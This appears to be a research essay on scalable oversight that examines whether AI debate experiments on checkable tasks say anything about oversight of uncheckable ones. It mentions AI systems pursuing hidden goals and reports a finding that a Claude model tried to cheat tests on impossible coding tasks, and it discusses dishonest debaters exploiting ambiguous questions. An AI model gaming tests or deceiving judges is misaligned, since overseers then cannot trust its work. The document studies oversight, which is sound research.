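Bowkis and colleagues' main example is estimating how likely a new AI system is to be pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate combines many pieces of research, and an overseer who finds no fault in any of them can still combine them badly. Suppose ten experiments suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, all ten experiments will be misleading only about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they could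 all be misleading 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and similar methods may not work here, because none has a good way of dealing with pieces of evidence that share the same weaknesses.

Developers also need oversight on some tasks that have automatic checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when its coding task was impossible. Maintainers reject many patches that pass their tests. These cases suggest that the need for oversight does not always rise as answers become harder to check, but some of the most important uses of oversight are clearly on tasks without an answer key.

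### How narrow the choice has been

Researchers studying debate have relied heavily on a few kinds of question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about science-fiction stories from the QuALITY collection in front of judges who had not read the stories. Khan and colleagues used stories from the same part of the collection with AI debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added eight other tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images.

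Later researchers moved further from reading comprehension. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual puzzles. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft.

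| Experiment | Task | Source of the reference standard | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Questions about science-fiction stories | Stored answers that every untimed reader chose | Which of two answers is right |
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about science-fiction stories | Stored answers that every untimed reader chose | Which of two answers is right |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Nine existing question sets | Stored answers, some paired with computer-generated wrong ones | Which of two answers is right |
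| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Claims about COVID-19 | A factual verdict on each claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming problems and visual puzzles | Test cases and hidden solutions | Whether a proposed solution is correct |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Competition-style mathematics | Stored final answers | Whether a proposed solution is correct |
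| Carro and colleagues | Statements about science and technology | The researchers' own true and false statements | Which of two statements is right |

The subjects have become more varied, but in all seven experiments the judge chooses between two verdicts, one of which counts as correct. No judge evaluates a research plan or a safety assessment. Three of the seven used QuALITY, as did four other debate experiments that Kenton and colleagues (2026) review. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debates on the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, and again asked the judge to identify the correct side.

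Michael and colleagues used questions about fiction because judges could almost never guess the answers from what they already knew. In 91% of debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available question sets, found most too easy for current models or unreliably labelled, and picked the hardest ones with dependable automatic checks. They leave open whether their results would apply to work that no program can check.

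### Debate with and without hidden text

The argument depends most on the claim that the task features that make answers checkable also affect uplift. If they didn't, results on checkable tasks would carry over to other tasks, no matter how much developers needed oversight on them.

In the QuALITY experiments, debaters argue over questions whose answers can be found in a story. The experimenter can trust the stored answer because careful readers found it in the text. The honest debater can quote the same passage to the judge, and software confirms that the quotation is genuine. A debater arguing about whether a research programme will succeed has no such passage to quote.

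The next table compares debates about text hidden from the judge with debates where the judge can see all the text the debaters can. For Khan and colleagues, the comparison figure is the judges' accuracy alone; for Michael and colleagues, it is their accuracy after consultancy; and for Carro and colleagues, it is their accuracy before reading the debate.

| Experiment | Judges | Hidden text? | Comparison | With debate |
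|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | Yes | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Yes | 48% | 76% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Yes | 74% | 84% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | No | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | No | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Khan and colleagues found a gain of 28 points for both people and models. Results without hidden text range from a gain of 16 points to a loss of six, though the loss was not statistically significant. People judging claims about COVID-19 also gained less than people did in the story experiments, improving from 63.2% to 70.1%.

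Kenton and colleagues (2024) offer a fairer comparison because they used the same models as judges and debaters on both kinds of task. On tasks with hidden text, three of the four judge models were more accurate after a debate than alone. On tasks without hidden text, GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037), but Gemini Pro 1.0 did not improve significantly (p = 0.1). The other two did worse after a debate, although one was probably too weak to follow the arguments and the other was the same model as the debaters.

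Debate can still help when nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues compared it with a form of consultancy in which the model argues for its own solution. They scored judges by averaging two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. A critic raised this score by between 7 and 16 points for three of their five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In programming, the judge can check a critic's claim that the code fails on a particular input by working through that input.

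The uplift in the experiments by Khan and colleagues may have come mainly from judges seeing parts of the story, and less from hearing one debater expose the other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2024) note that quotations alone helped these judges more than quotations combined with arguments. More rounds of debate did not help. A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, compared with 76% for debate.

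Kenton and colleagues (2024) read 12 debates that had misled their strongest judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. Khan and colleagues had used only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Filtering questions this way makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes ambiguity that dishonest debaters could otherwise exploit.

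These results don't isolate the effect of checkability, because the tasks differ in many other ways. Judges who haven't read a story are close to guessing, so they have more room to improve than a model that already answers 85% of the questions correctly. The experiments also used different debaters and different comparisons. Carro and colleagues' participants started below 50% accuracy, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Almost nine points of their 16-point gain only brought them up to 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

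All these tasks also had answer keys, so the results don't measure uplift on uncheckable tasks. Because uplift varied between kinds of checkable task, it is risky to assume that it would be the same on uncheckable ones.

### When checkable tasks understate the benefit

The bias can also make the uplift from an assistant look too small. Suppose the checkable 30% of tasks are short calculations that overseers can mostly do themselves, scoring 90% alone and 95% with an assistant. The other 70% involve reviewing research plans, where overseers are right 55% of the time alone and 75% with an assistant that points out weaknesses they would have missed. The experimenter would report an uplift of 5 points, but the average over all tasks is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5 points.

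An answer format that is easy to score can also hide a benefit. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) examined how well a second model could identify a first model's wrong answers. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, how much more capable the second model was made no detectable difference (a correlation of 0.12). On TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions in their own words, more capable second models did better (0.63). A researcher who tested only multiple-choice questions might conclude that using a more capable second model doesn't help.

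The argument therefore shows only that uplift on checkable tasks may be a poor guide to uplift on other tasks. Nobody can say in general whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate. The hidden-text experiments give some reason to expect an overestimate for debate, at least where debaters would have no decisive evidence to show.

### Checkable tasks as a first test

One reply is that researchers have to start with checkable tasks. Elasky and colleagues say their experiment tests a prerequisite for using debate in training, not the whole case for it. If debate doesn't help a judge when a decisive passage or a failing input is available, there is little reason to expect it to help when neither exists.

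Passing such a test removes one reason to reject a method, but it doesn't show how much the method would help on other tasks. Failing it may only mean that researchers tried a weak version. Anyone who gave up on debate after its first results, for example, would have done so too early. In early experiments with QuALITY, short debates did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Michael and colleagues then found that longer debates between people worked better than consultancy, but found no such difference with GPT-4 as the debater. A few months later, Khan and colleagues got clear gains with GPT-4-Turbo.

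Recchia and colleagues recommend that the first tests include cases where the judge starts with a wrong belief, and that researchers check whether extra time or computing power then makes the judge more or less accurate. A method that only confirms what judges already think could pass a test without such cases.

### Paying to check a small sample

Another reply is that answers can usually be checked, but checking them takes a lot of work. For a question with no answer key, a panel of specialists might spend a week reading the literature, running an analysis and arguing until they reach a verdict. Researchers could do this for a small random sample of the work that developers care about. This would measure uplift on that work directly, unlike another experiment on science-fiction stories.

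However, the sample must be large enough to show whether assistance helps. Suppose overseers are right 55% of the time alone and 70% with assistance. With 50 questions, the measured improvement of 15 points would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the experimenter couldn't rule out that the assistance does nothing. With 200 questions, the margin would be about nine points. At $5,000 per question, the larger sample would cost $1 million, though researchers could reuse it to test other methods.

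*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes that specialists could reduce their work on multiple-choice questions by identifying the correct answer to a few and only ruling out options on the rest. This would not work for an open-ended research plan.

Paying for a panel of specialists also doesn't produce a reliable verdict if they share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have confirmed its existence, however long they deliberated. Physicists changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and a new theory in 1905. For some questions, even an expensive panel would produce a wrong answer key that everyone trusted, so experimenters would have to wait for better evidence.

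### Comparing uplift at different costs of checking

Researchers could also group questions by how much they cost to check and plot the uplift for each group. If uplift stayed at 15 points for questions that cost $5, $50, $500 and $5,000 to check, it would be more reasonable to expect a similar benefit on questions that cost slightly more. If it fell from 15 points to 12, 9 and 6, developers would have good reason to expect even less benefit on those questions. Neither result would establish how much uplift there is on questions that nobody can check.

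Errors in the answer keys could also produce a falling line. Experts probably make more mistakes on questions that are harder to check, and independent errors in a key shrink the measured uplift. This table shows the effect for questions with two options and a true uplift that stays at 15 points.

| Questions | Key error rate | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | 2% | 14.4 |
| Moderately expensive | 10% | 12.0 |
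| Very expensive | 20% | 9.0 |

The method works equally well on all three groups, but its measured benefit falls by more than a third. Researchers would have to estimate each group's error rate and correct for it before drawing the line.

The groups would probably also differ in subject and difficulty. A better-controlled approach is to keep the questions the same and change only what the debaters can show the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included GPQA questions in two forms. In one, the debaters could quote an expert's explanation of the answer, and in the other they had only the question. Their significance tests pool all the tasks of each type, so they don't compare these two forms separately. The explanation also tells the debaters which answer is right, so the forms differ in more than the evidence available to the judge. Giving debaters the explanation in both forms, but letting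 them quote it in only one, would show how much of the uplift comes from having something the judge can verify.
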